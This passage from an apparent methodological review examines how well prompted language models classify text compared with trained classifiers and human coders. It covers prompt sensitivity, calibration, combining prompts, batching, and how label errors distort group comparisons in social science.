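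The UKP results look less impressive against the right baseline, which is always answering "no argument". That would score about 56%, while random guessing, the baseline Pietroń and colleagues use, scores 33.3%. Llama-3.1-3B scored 53.5%, below the "no argument" baseline.

Taking a vote among a model's answers to the four prompts, and breaking ties by its stated certainty, raised GPT-5.2's score on UKP to 80.4% and that of the larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, from 77.2% to 82.1%. This reversed the order of the top two models, so their ranking depends on how the researcher combines the answers.

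Pietroń and colleagues also tested whether models give the same labels when a prompt is repeated. They ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.6, which adds some randomness to the choice of words. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. For models larger than Llama 8B, it was typically above 0.8, which is high. They left out GPT-5.2, the best model, because of the cost, so the stability of its labels is unknown. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate, since a model can make the same mistake all three times.

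Pietroń and colleagues compare the models with trained classifiers using scores from earlier work. On UKP, GPT-5.2 has an F1 of 77.3, against 57.7 for BERT and 68.5 for a system that combined BERT with GPT-4. On Args.me, its accuracy is 91.9%, against 85.3% for BERT and 89.6% for the combined system. The lead on UKP is too large to be sampling error. But the researchers tested the largest models on random subsets of the collections and did not train a new classifier for the same texts, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

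Some of the F1 scores for Args.me seem to be wrong. GPT-5.2's average F1 over the four prompts is 61.0, which is hardly possible with an accuracy of 91.9% on two fairly balanced classes. Two-thirds of 91.9 is 61.3, so the calculation probably averaged in a zero for a third class, "no argument", which does not occur in Args.me.

Bucher and Martini's general conclusion therefore no longer holds. For sentiment, and probably for stance in arguments, a good prompted model can now match or beat a small classifier trained on thousands of examples. Their advice to fine-tune still makes sense for very large collections. In the South Slavic study, the fine-tuned classifier for parliamentary topics took 0.02 seconds per speech, while most prompted models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds and GPT-5 took 5.5. Processing a million speeches one at a time would take less than six hours with the fine-tuned classifier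 and about two months with GPT-5. A fine-tuned classifier also cannot return a label outside the given set. The small DeepSeek model did so for 8% of the news articles, and most of the other open models did so for less than 1%.

### Everyday categories and codebook categories

A codebook is a written set of rules that tells coders what belongs in each category. These rules often cannot be inferred from the category's name. For example, the researchers who labelled one set of rheumatology trials counted the injection of a drug into an arthritic joint as a procedure, and therefore as a non-drug treatment, although most people would say that a trial of such an injection is about a drug.

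Buitrago-Garcia, Courvoisier and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Classifiers for Categorizing RCT Abstracts by Intervention Type*, used these trials to test how well two small entailment models could sort 1,054 abstracts into drug and non-drug trials. The model based on DeBERTa reached 88.1% with the labels "drug" and "non-drug", while a person with no experience in rheumatology or in reviewing evidence reached 85.9%. Always answering "non-drug" would get 57.1%.

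The 88.1% is the best result from seven sets of labels tried on the same abstracts, so it somewhat overstates how well the model performs. With the labels "drug intervention" and "other", the same model scored 70.3%. The human score may also be too high, because an expert produced the reference labels by checking that person's work, and people who check existing labels tend to leave doubtful ones unchanged.

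The untrained person and the model based on BART, another small entailment model, both had trouble with procedures such as joint injections, and with food supplements, vitamins and biological treatments. Neither knew the rules for these cases. When Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues tested the entailment models on eleven finer categories of non-drug treatment, accuracy ranged from 92.6% for "surgical" to about zero for "device" and "wellness". "Surgical" means much the same in a codebook as it does elsewhere, which may explain the high accuracy for that category.

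Selecting articles for a medical review is harder still, although it requires only a yes or a no. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) used 15 datasets of abstracts considered for reviews of drug classes such as statins and opioids. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows the precision at each level of recall when the abstracts are ranked by the model's probability of "yes". A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of abstracts that belong in the review, which was about 0.19 on average.

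| | Average area over 15 datasets |
|---|---|
| Four prompted models, no examples | 0.363 |
| Best of the four, no examples (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.403 |
| Best prompted model, three similar examples (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.495 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.474 |
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 0.499 |
| Fine-tuned SciDeBERTa | 0.531 |
| Tuned random forest on word counts | 0.556 |

Naive Bayes and random forests, which are much older than large language models and here used only word counts, beat every zero-shot model by a wide margin. But they had an advantage that has little to do with understanding medicine. They were trained on hundreds of the reviewers' decisions, from which they could infer something about the rules the reviewers had used. The language models had to judge whether a text was "an abstract of a high-quality article on" the drug class in question, and their prompt did not include those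 rules. Without the rules, they accepted too many abstracts. They found 92% of the articles that belonged in a review, but only 24% of the abstracts they accepted belonged there.

The few-shot results support this reading. Adding three randomly chosen labelled abstracts did not help, with an average area of 0.357. Choosing the three most similar to the abstract being classified raised the average to between 0.468 and 0.476, depending on the similarity measure. The models seem to have gained from seeing how the reviewers had decided similar cases, an advantage that a trained classifier also has. Proboszcz and Cichosz used small and mid-sized models for the zero-shot tests and did not supply the actual inclusion criteria, so a frontier model with those criteria might do much better.

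A classifier trained on fewer than 200 examples can be more accurate than zero-shot language models. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) classified public submissions about where Germany should store its nuclear waste into 14 administrative categories, such as "Verfahren" (procedure) and "Endlagerkonzept" (repository concept). They trained logistic regression, a simple linear model, on embedding vectors of 189 submissions, or about 14 per category. Over ten random divisions of the data, it was more accurate than every zero-shot language model they tried, including one with 72 billion parameters. Even a linear model that used only sequences of two or three characters was more accurate than several of the language models.

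These texts were probably not in any model's training data, so contamination is less of a concern than in most tests. However, the language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they were given only the category names, with no explanation of what an agency files under "procedure".

The South Slavic results partly fit the same pattern. The fine-tuned classifiers beat most prompted models on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps a model follow those guidelines, but that general knowledge is enough for sentiment.

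This explanation fits the genre results better than the topic results. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues cite their own earlier work on both topic tasks as examples of language models labelling existing texts. The topic classifiers therefore probably learned how a language model applies the guidelines, and some of their advantage may come from training on a strong model's labels. The genre result is limited because each South Slavic genre set has only 80 texts, which gives a margin of error of nearly 9 points at an accuracy of 80%, and because the annotators had removed difficult cases. On the English genre set, which is a random sample of web pages, the researchers report no comparable advantage for fine-tuning.

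### Few labels and many

In the South Slavic study, the tasks that depend more on the guidelines also have more labels: 3 for sentiment, 8 for genre, 17 for news topics and 22 for parliamentary topics. The prompted models' difficulties could therefore come from the number of labels rather than the codebook. The drug reviews show that a task with only two labels can be hard. BANKING77, a public set of messages to a bank, is the opposite case. It has 77 labels, but most of their names are self-explanatory, such as "card payment fee charged".

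In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in any of these comparisons, on these messages. It reached 86.0% accuracy with no labelled examples, so a long list of labels is evidently not a major obstacle for a strong model.

It is a bigger obstacle for small models, which Wu and colleagues wanted to improve. In their method, GPT-5.6 Sol sees only the list of labels and a description of the task. Once, before any message arrives, it writes a definition and keywords for each label, and rules for telling similar labels apart. For each message, a search step uses the definitions and keywords to pick the 15 most plausible labels, along with up to five relevant rules. A small model then reads the message, the 15 definitions and the rules, and chooses a label. The table shows the results on BANKING77,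 averaged over three runs for the small model.

| | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, label names only | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, names and definitions of all labels | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one labelled example per label | 74.8% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 15 likely labels with definitions | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 15 likely labels with definitions and rules | 77.5% | 76.6% |
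| GPT-5.6 Sol, directly | 86.0% | 85.3% |

Explaining the labels and shortening the list raised the small model's accuracy by more than eight points. The model also did better this way than with a labelled example of every category. So the meaning and number of the labels accounted for part of its difficulty. The search step rarely excluded the right label, which was among the 15 candidates for 97.2% of the messages.

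The rules for similar labels added only 0.4 points for Qwen3.5-4B, and five rules chosen at random were slightly worse than none. For a weaker model, Ministral-3-3B, well-chosen rules added 5.7 points. With all this help, Qwen3.5-4B still scored more than eight points below GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol may encode more about what the labels mean than it wrote down, or it may interpret the messages better.

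The method's main advantage is its low cost. Classifying 1,000 messages directly with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.11, while the small model cost $0.06, plus a one-time $3.40 for the definitions and rules. The method becomes cheaper after about 840 messages. Wu and colleagues did not fine-tune a classifier on BANKING77's 10,003 labelled training messages, so their results do not show whether such a classifier would score below 86%.

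Having more labels matters most when some of them are hard to tell apart. BTZSC's two emotion sets have 6 and 32 labels, all with everyday meanings, yet Mistral-Nemo averaged only 0.36 on them. A list of 32 emotions is bound to include some with similar meanings, and two careful readers could easily choose different ones for the same conversation. A low score on such a set may partly reflect how arbitrary the reference labels are.

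### What averages cannot show about causes

BTZSC includes three Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters each. The embedding model averages 0.59, the ordinary instruction-tuned model 0.66 and the reranker 0.72. Because the models share a family and size, differences in pretraining are unlikely to explain much of the gap. It could come from their later training or from how Aarab scored them, and the averages fit both explanations equally well. The reranker judged each label separately, while the instruction-tuned model chose among option letters.

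Prompted models succeed most consistently at sentiment classification, but this provides very little evidence about where the ability comes from, because all four explanations predict high scores.

Weak results on codebook categories are also ambiguous. In the South Slavic study, the tasks with detailed guidelines are also the ones with private test sets. If prompted models do worse on these tasks, it could be because the prompt leaves out some of the rules or because the models could not have seen the answers in training. Testing models on a public test set with an unfamiliar codebook, and on a private one with everyday categories, would separate these explanations.

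Aarab also found that language models that scored higher on entailment tests scored higher on classification. Classification may rely on the ability to judge entailment, but better training data would probably improve both abilities even if neither depended on the other.

*Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Chae and Davidson, 2025) compares ten models under four training regimes on stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text favours or opposes something. Because the task is fixed, differences between tasks cannot explain differences in the results. The models range from tens of millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, however, and models that differ so much in size usually differ in their pretraining text too. This design therefore cannot isolate the effect of pretraining unless some of the comparisons use the same starting model.

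## Experiments that change only the prompt

The effect of a prompt's wording is easier to isolate than that of training data or model size, because researchers can change the prompt while keeping the model's weights and the test texts the same. They vary the phrasing, the punctuation, the names of the labels or the order in which the prompt lists them. Most also limit randomness by reading the model's probabilities directly or by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. Any change in the predicted labels is then almost certainly due to the prompt.

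Changing only the prompt shows how much a reported score depends on the choice of prompt, which the researcher may have made quickly. In the rheumatology trials, for example, different label names changed one entailment model's accuracy by almost 18 points. When the new prompt means the same as the old one, such changes are called prompt sensitivity. This design cannot show which stage of training gave a model its ability, because every version of the prompt is tested on the same weights.

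### Colons, spaces and capital letters

In an early and widely cited study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt across 53 tasks, 34 of them classification and 19 multiple choice. For example, one format might introduce the text with "Passage:" and another with "PASSAGE", or one might label the options with letters and another with Roman numerals. Each prompt contained one or five worked examples, so these are few-shot results and may not carry over exactly to zero-shot prompts.

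Across ten formats drawn at random for each task, the median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. With the open model LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 points. A single edit could produce a large gap.

| Edit (each row is a different task) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces | 4.3% | 82.6% |
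| Numbering two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Deleting the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Writing "comment" and "answer" in small letters instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task in the top row sorts passages into four types of stereotype, so random guessing would score about 25%. The score of 4.3% with the colons in place therefore suggests a systematic error. The model may have assigned nearly every passage to one rare category, and calibration should correct that kind of label preference.

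Sclar and colleagues found no format that was good in general. Formats that suited one model often did badly with another, and a series of small edits was no more likely to move accuracy steadily in one direction than chance would predict. The choice of format can also change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least two points 14% of the time. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to format, with a median accuracy gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a largest gap of 56.

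### Bare prompts and full instructions

Pecher and colleagues suspected that many studies had found high sensitivity because their prompts barely described the task. For each kind of task, they took ten minimal prompts from earlier studies and based ten instruction prompts on related work. Where they could not find ten that differed enough, they had GPT-4o write more and checked them by hand. A minimal prompt for film reviews is the review followed by "All in all, the film was". An instruction prompt states the task and the labels, as in "Decide whether the sentiment of the sentence is: negative or positive."

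They tested five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version (pretrained only) and an instruction-tuned version. Three of the seven datasets were for ordinary classification: film reviews, news articles on four topics (AG News), and texts expressing one of seven emotions. The other four contained multiple-choice questions.

On multiple choice, accuracy varied by about 2 to 3% across the instruction prompts and by 20 to 30% across the minimal ones. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with instructions, so the main benefit was consistency. However, all ten instruction prompts end with "Answer:", while only two of the ten minimal prompts do. The others end in phrases such as "Everything points to" or "I think it is". Label-token scoring uses the probabilities immediately after the last word, so the varied endings could explain part of the wider spread even if the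 instructions made no difference.

The minimal prompts for emotions also differ in meaning. "Reading this, one might feel" refers to the reader's emotion, while "It can be interpreted as expressing" refers to the writer's. A story by someone who is ashamed may well make its readers angry, so variation in the results between such prompts is hardly a fault in the model.

For ordinary classification, full instructions helped less reliably. The base versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B often did worse with instructions than without. This mostly stopped when the researchers used the instruction-tuned versions, added examples or calibrated the probabilities, except on AG News, where minimal prompts still did clearly better.

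Pecher and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be responsible, perhaps because test material leaked into training. Another possibility is the sentence-completion explanation. The minimal prompts for news include "This topic is about", which leads naturally to "sports" or "business", whereas people rarely write "All in all, the film was positive". Consistent with this, the label tokens had lower probabilities in the cases where instruction prompts did worse, including on AG News. One could test the explanation by scoring the film reviews with "good" and "bad" instead, which should help the minimal prompts much more than the instruction prompts.

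### Label probabilities and what the layers contain

Prompts that gave the label tokens higher probabilities also tended to give higher accuracy. The correlation was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B. A researcher without labelled data could therefore use the label probabilities to spot a bad prompt.

The highest of these correlations probably overstates how well this would work within one task. Pecher and colleagues report one figure per model, which suggests that they pooled datasets with different numbers of labels. The average probability across seven emotion labels cannot exceed one seventh, while the average across two sentiment labels can reach one half, and seven-way classification is usually less accurate. Pooling would therefore produce some correlation even if the probabilities were useless for picking the best of ten prompts.

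The researchers then put labelled training texts into a prompt, ran the model, and saved the output of every layer. For each layer, they trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label from that output, and tested it on new texts. From the middle layers onwards, the probes were nearly as accurate as they were when the prompt contained worked examples. The kind of prompt made little difference to the probes' accuracy on film reviews and news. On emotions, the probes were more accurate with the instruction prompts, and on multiple choice, the minimal prompts lowered the probes' accuracy by about 10% on average.

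So with a vague prompt, the model still represents whether a film review is positive but has difficulty turning this into the right word. For harder tasks, the vague prompt also affects the representation. But a probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it shows only that the layer contains enough information to separate the classes. It doesn't show that the model would use that information when asked.

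Pecher and colleagues call their probes linear, but they used support vector machines with an RBF kernel, which can fit curved boundaries between classes. When they tried a linear method, its accuracy fell below chance in the later layers, and they concluded that the labels are encoded non-linearly there. This conclusion is doubtful, because the model rescales its final layer and then converts it to word scores with a linear step. A fault in fitting the linear probes seems at least as likely.

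### Examples and calibration as remedies

Adding two worked examples per class to the prompt was the most dependable remedy in these tests, although the classification is then no longer zero-shot. It raised accuracy and reduced the variation between prompts, for both minimal and instruction prompts. Switching from the base to the instruction-tuned model raised accuracy by about 1 to 15% with minimal prompts and 6 to 21% with instruction prompts.

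Calibration, which divides out a model's preference for certain labels, helped almost as much as examples but less consistently. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, it was 1.5% better than examples on film reviews and 8% worse on AG News. Using both helped little more than using one, so they probably correct the same problem. A newer method, which appends many "unknown" tokens to the prompt and averages the label probabilities over them, often lowered accuracy, sometimes below random guessing.

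### Is the model, the prompt or the scoring at fault?

Pecher and colleagues attribute much of the models' prompt sensitivity to vague prompts. Molfese and colleagues point to the methods that extract an answer from the model's output. The older view, which Sclar and colleagues' results seemed to support, is that the models themselves are fragile.

The best evidence against the scoring methods comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. Scoring Gemma-2-9B by the probabilities of the answer options on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, gave accuracies from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote its answer and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it was correct, accuracy averaged 90% with a standard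 deviation of half a point.

An accuracy of 25% is about what guessing would give, so with some templates the option probabilities evidently contained almost no information about an answer that the model could write correctly. Sclar and colleagues also found that the effect of formatting depended on the scoring method. When they required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single formatting edits changed accuracy by at least five points, but only 11% did when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers.

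Scoring does not explain all of the effect of changing the prompt. When people checked a sample of the written answers in Hua and colleagues' study, they found that for 27% of the questions the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average accuracy.

Vague prompts cannot be the whole cause either. For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts that asked for the same thing and listed the same labels. The task was to sort 500 questions from the public TREC dataset by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a location or a person. GPT-4o mini scored between 54.6% and 80.8% depending on the prompt, and LLaMA-3.1-8B between 39.2% and 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question and worst when asked what kind of answer the asker would expect.

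The vague-prompt explanation could still be right, because these prompts name the categories without defining them, and "entity" and "description" are not everyday types of answer. A prompt may therefore be too vague even if it contains an instruction and a full list of labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives this some support, since it found that clarifying an incomplete codebook raised agreement among people as well as between people and models.

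Testing the newest models shows more directly whether fragility disappears as models improve. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. Word-level changes included typos and split words, while padding added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the benchmarks, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each group.

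| | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Padding is the clearest test, because a stray quotation mark makes a question no harder to understand. It lowered the score of the smallest of these models by over 21 points and the scores of the two commercial models by less than two. This kind of fragility does seem to be a defect of the model that better models largely don't have. Typos are different because they damage the text itself and might slow down a human reader too. Reasoning in writing doesn't help much against them either. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss from the most harmful word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

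GPT-5's drop in performance when the prompt is paraphrased is harder to dismiss, although Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once and limited the model's reasoning. Bad scoring can produce the largest swings in measured performance, and vague prompts add to them, but a strong model given a clear question is still somewhat sensitive to wording.

### Equal accuracy, different labels

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual labels change. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 texts with each of two prompts, so it mislabels 100 texts each time. If there are only two possible labels and the same 100 texts are wrong both times, the two sets of labels are identical. If the errors never overlap, the labels differ on 200 texts, or 40%. In general, two prompts with the same accuracy a, where a is at least one half, can produce different labels for up to a fraction 2(1 − a)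 of the texts.

Actual prompts fall somewhere in between. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording questions usually changed a model's accuracy by less than five points, while many of its answers changed even when accuracy barely moved. Romanou and colleagues measured something similar by splitting the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between prompts for the same question.

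Prompts accounted for more than a quarter of the total variance for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If prompts account for a quarter of it, two randomly chosen versions of the prompt will produce one right answer and one wrong answer on 2 × 0.04 = 8% of questions. If they account for half, the figure is 16%.

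Liu proposes treating prompts like human coders and reporting how well they agree, which he calls inter-prompt reliability. For prompts i and j and N texts, the pairwise agreement rate is

PAR(i, j) = (number of texts to which i and j give the same label) / N.

GPT-4o mini gave the same label under any two prompts to about 71% of the TREC questions on average. Liu compared this with a second task, rating the truthfulness of 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale. The labels seemed far more consistent across prompts on this task, and Liu concluded that factual knowledge stabilises a model's answers.

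The PolitiFact numbers do not support this well. The apparent consistency comes from a measure that gives partial credit for a nearby grade. When Liu required exact matches, pairs of prompts led to the same grade on only 46 to 71% of the statements, so no pair exceeded the TREC average for GPT-4o mini. The variation between pairs was low, but that means only that most pairs disagreed at similar rates. The partial credit also makes the models look more accurate than they were. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 0.709, and always choosing a middle grade would score 0.70 if the grades were evenly spaced and each had the same number of statements.

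Agreement can be much higher on a simple yes-or-no label. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which labels work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation, compared its original prompt with three rewordings. The rewordings gave the same label as the original for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. If each task has a right answer, one of the two prompts must be wrong whenever they disagree. Even without human labels, 84.3% agreement therefore implies that the two prompts have an average error rate of at least 7.85%.

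### Combining prompts

Taking a majority vote over several prompts makes the labels more stable. In Liu's TREC test, agreement for GPT-4o mini rose from 71% between single prompts to about 95% between the majority votes of groups of ten. The test had only 20 prompts, so two random groups of ten would share five on average, and some of the increase may come from this overlap.

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models whether content that included images was safe or unsafe. They used 15 prompts with the same task, labels and answer position. For a typical input, the probability of "unsafe" varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were most often wrong on the inputs where this probability varied most.

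Weng and colleagues judged the probabilities by their average log loss, the same penalty that pretraining uses. In 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, averaging the 15 probabilities gave a lower loss than the best single prompt. They also tried calibrating the scores with a correction fitted to labelled examples, instead of relying on a blank input. They fitted the correction on one benchmark and applied it to another.

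| Average log loss over seven models (lower is better) | Benchmark that supplied the labels | Other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 prompts, no calibration | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One prompt, chosen and calibrated with labels | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts, calibrated with labels | 0.566 | 0.651 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

With suitable labelled data, a single well-chosen, calibrated prompt did best on one benchmark and needed a fifteenth of the computing used to average 15 prompts. On the other benchmark, the calibrated average did better than the single prompt, but the uncalibrated average did worse than always answering 0.5. Averaging removes much of the noise from wording, but it did not fully correct the models' general overconfidence.

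### Many texts in one prompt

Researchers usually send a model one text at a time, so they pay for the same instructions thousands of times. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary by having eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets in each prompt. The prompts included two examples per class, so the experiment was not strictly zero-shot.

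Six of the eight models lost less than two points of accuracy when the number of tweets per prompt rose from 1 to 100, while the cost fell by more than 80%. Accuracy was more likely to drop in batches of more than 100 tweets, and two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, partly because their output no longer had a usable format. When sorting tweets by topic, some models became more accurate in larger batches, possibly because seeing other tweets made the boundaries between topics clearer.

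Pipal and colleagues also asked for several kinds of label at once. Asking for ten per tweet lowered scores by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano, and asking for 25 lowered them by 1.6 to 6.1 points for the same seven models. A prompt that asked for only four kinds of label, but was padded to the same length with filler text, did as well as the short prompt with four. The loss therefore came from applying many sets of categories, not from the length of the prompt.

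The savings are real, but the researchers are too reassuring about quality. They note that the loss of accuracy is smaller than the 6 to 21% of tweets on which human coders disagreed. This compares a change in average accuracy with the share of individual tweets that were labelled differently. Classifying tweets in batches of 100 could be as accurate as classifying them one at a time and still change many of the labels. The relevant figure is the share of tweets whose label changed, which could be calculated from the researchers' published outputs. The researchers also tested each condition with only one random order of the tweets, so the results do not show how much a tweet's label depends on its neighbours in the batch.

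### Reporting prompt variation

A sound report includes the full text of every prompt, with its spaces and line breaks, and explains how the model's output was converted to a label. It also identifies who wrote the prompt variants. Liu wrote all 20 of his, and one person's phrasing probably varies less than that of several researchers. Romanou and colleagues point out that prompts reworded by a language model may be unusually easy for other models to process.

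Researchers should report the average accuracy across prompts along with the standard deviation, the lowest and highest values, and the number of prompts. The gap between the best and worst prompts means little without the number of prompts, because the gap can only grow as more are tried. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the gap by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Researchers who pick the best prompt should measure its accuracy on texts they didn't use to choose it.

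The report should also include the share of texts on which pairs of prompts disagree, preferably corrected for chance agreement, and the share of outputs that contain no valid label. If the model's output is partly random, repeating the same prompt several times shows how much of the disagreement would occur without rewording. Researchers comparing two models should use the same set of prompts for both and count how often each one performs better. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

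## Use in social science: agreement with human coders and effects on findings

Social scientists usually label texts so that they can count them, for example to learn how often newspapers present a policy as a problem, or whether one party's tweets are more hostile than another's. They have relied on trained research assistants or, more cheaply, on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon's MTurk. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reported that ChatGPT did better than crowd workers at about a thirtieth of the cost.

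### ChatGPT against crowd workers

The comparison covered 6,183 texts, mostly tweets and news articles about content moderation (what social media sites remove or flag) and tweets by members of the US Congress. The researchers added 339 English tweets from January 2023 in case ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo) had memorised the older ones. The simplest task was to judge whether a text was relevant, and the hardest was to choose among fourteen ways of framing a policy. Another was to decide whether a tweet favoured keeping or repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. Crowd workers and ChatGPT received the same codebook as the political science students who supplied the reference labels.

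ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average. On the yes-or-no question of relevance, it scored 83% on the Congress tweets, 81% on the news articles and 70% on the older tweets about content moderation, but only 59% on the 2023 tweets. Gilardi and colleagues attribute the low score to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the prompt gave no examples. ChatGPT could evidently outperform crowd workers while still producing labels that few researchers would want to use.

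ChatGPT also looked more consistent than people, though consistent labels can still be wrong. Two runs gave the same label to 91% of texts at the default temperature and 97% at a lower one, while two trained students agreed on 79% and two crowd workers on 56%.

### Human labels as the measure of accuracy

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the trained students, measured only on texts that two students had labelled the same way. The students are therefore right by definition, so the study could not have found ChatGPT more accurate than them. The excluded texts were probably harder, so ChatGPT's accuracy on all the texts may have been lower. Pipal and colleagues reused the older tweets with reference labels that included the disputed cases, which the original team had settled afterwards. Cohen's kappa between the two students was 0.88 for relevance but only 0.63 for stance.

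Disagreement between coders limits the score that any model can get. Suppose that two coders agree on 79% of texts in a yes-or-no task, are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.79.

This gives q ≈ 0.88. A model that never made a mistake would score about 88% against either coder, and one as accurate as the coders would score 79%. Real coders tend to make mistakes on the same texts, which lowers this ceiling further. A model can exceed it only by sharing the coder's mistakes, as a classifier fine-tuned on that coder's labels might. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to decide in advance what level of agreement would be good enough for their purpose,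 given how well people agree on the task.

Nakamura and colleagues did not treat anyone's labels as the truth. They took one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts without discussing them. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks.

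Agreement among the three human coders varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and slightly below zero, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where the coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the coders' average was 0.28, and those models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

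The models also had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven more reliable studies, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. With three coders and two labels, the third coder's label is always the majority label when the other two disagree, so the models gave the majority label on about two-thirds of the disputed texts.

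These results support using current models in place of untrained human coders. They are weaker evidence about trained coders, because the three coders had no practice round and the codebooks were reconstructed from published articles with the help of GPT-5.5. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. When they clarified the codebook for one study, alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between several models and the coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. The coders may have agreed more partly because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before, but this cannot explain the models' gain. The two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

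Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did. This supports the finding of Gilardi and colleagues without assuming that either side is right. But it does little to explain why models can classify, since any competent readers should disagree about an ambiguous text, however they learned the task.

### How label errors create and hide differences

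Even a model that agrees well with human coders can mislead a researcher who compares groups. Suppose a model labels 1,000 tweets from each of two parties as hostile or not, and gets 900 right for each party. It mistakes Party A's violent language about crime for hostility and misses hostility that Party B expresses through sarcasm. The first two rows of the table show the results when the parties are equally hostile, and the last two show the opposite pattern of errors when they are not.

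| | Truly hostile | False alarms | Missed | Labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference: party A | 300 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| No real difference: party B | 300 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Real difference: party A | 400 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Real difference: party B | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

In the first case, a model with 90% accuracy produces a false difference of 20 percentage points, and in the second it hides a real difference of the same size. Errors distort the comparison less when they occur at the same rate in both parties. If the model missed 10% of hostile tweets and wrongly flagged 10% of the others in each party, true rates of 40% and 20% would be measured as 42% and 26%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16 but keep its direction.

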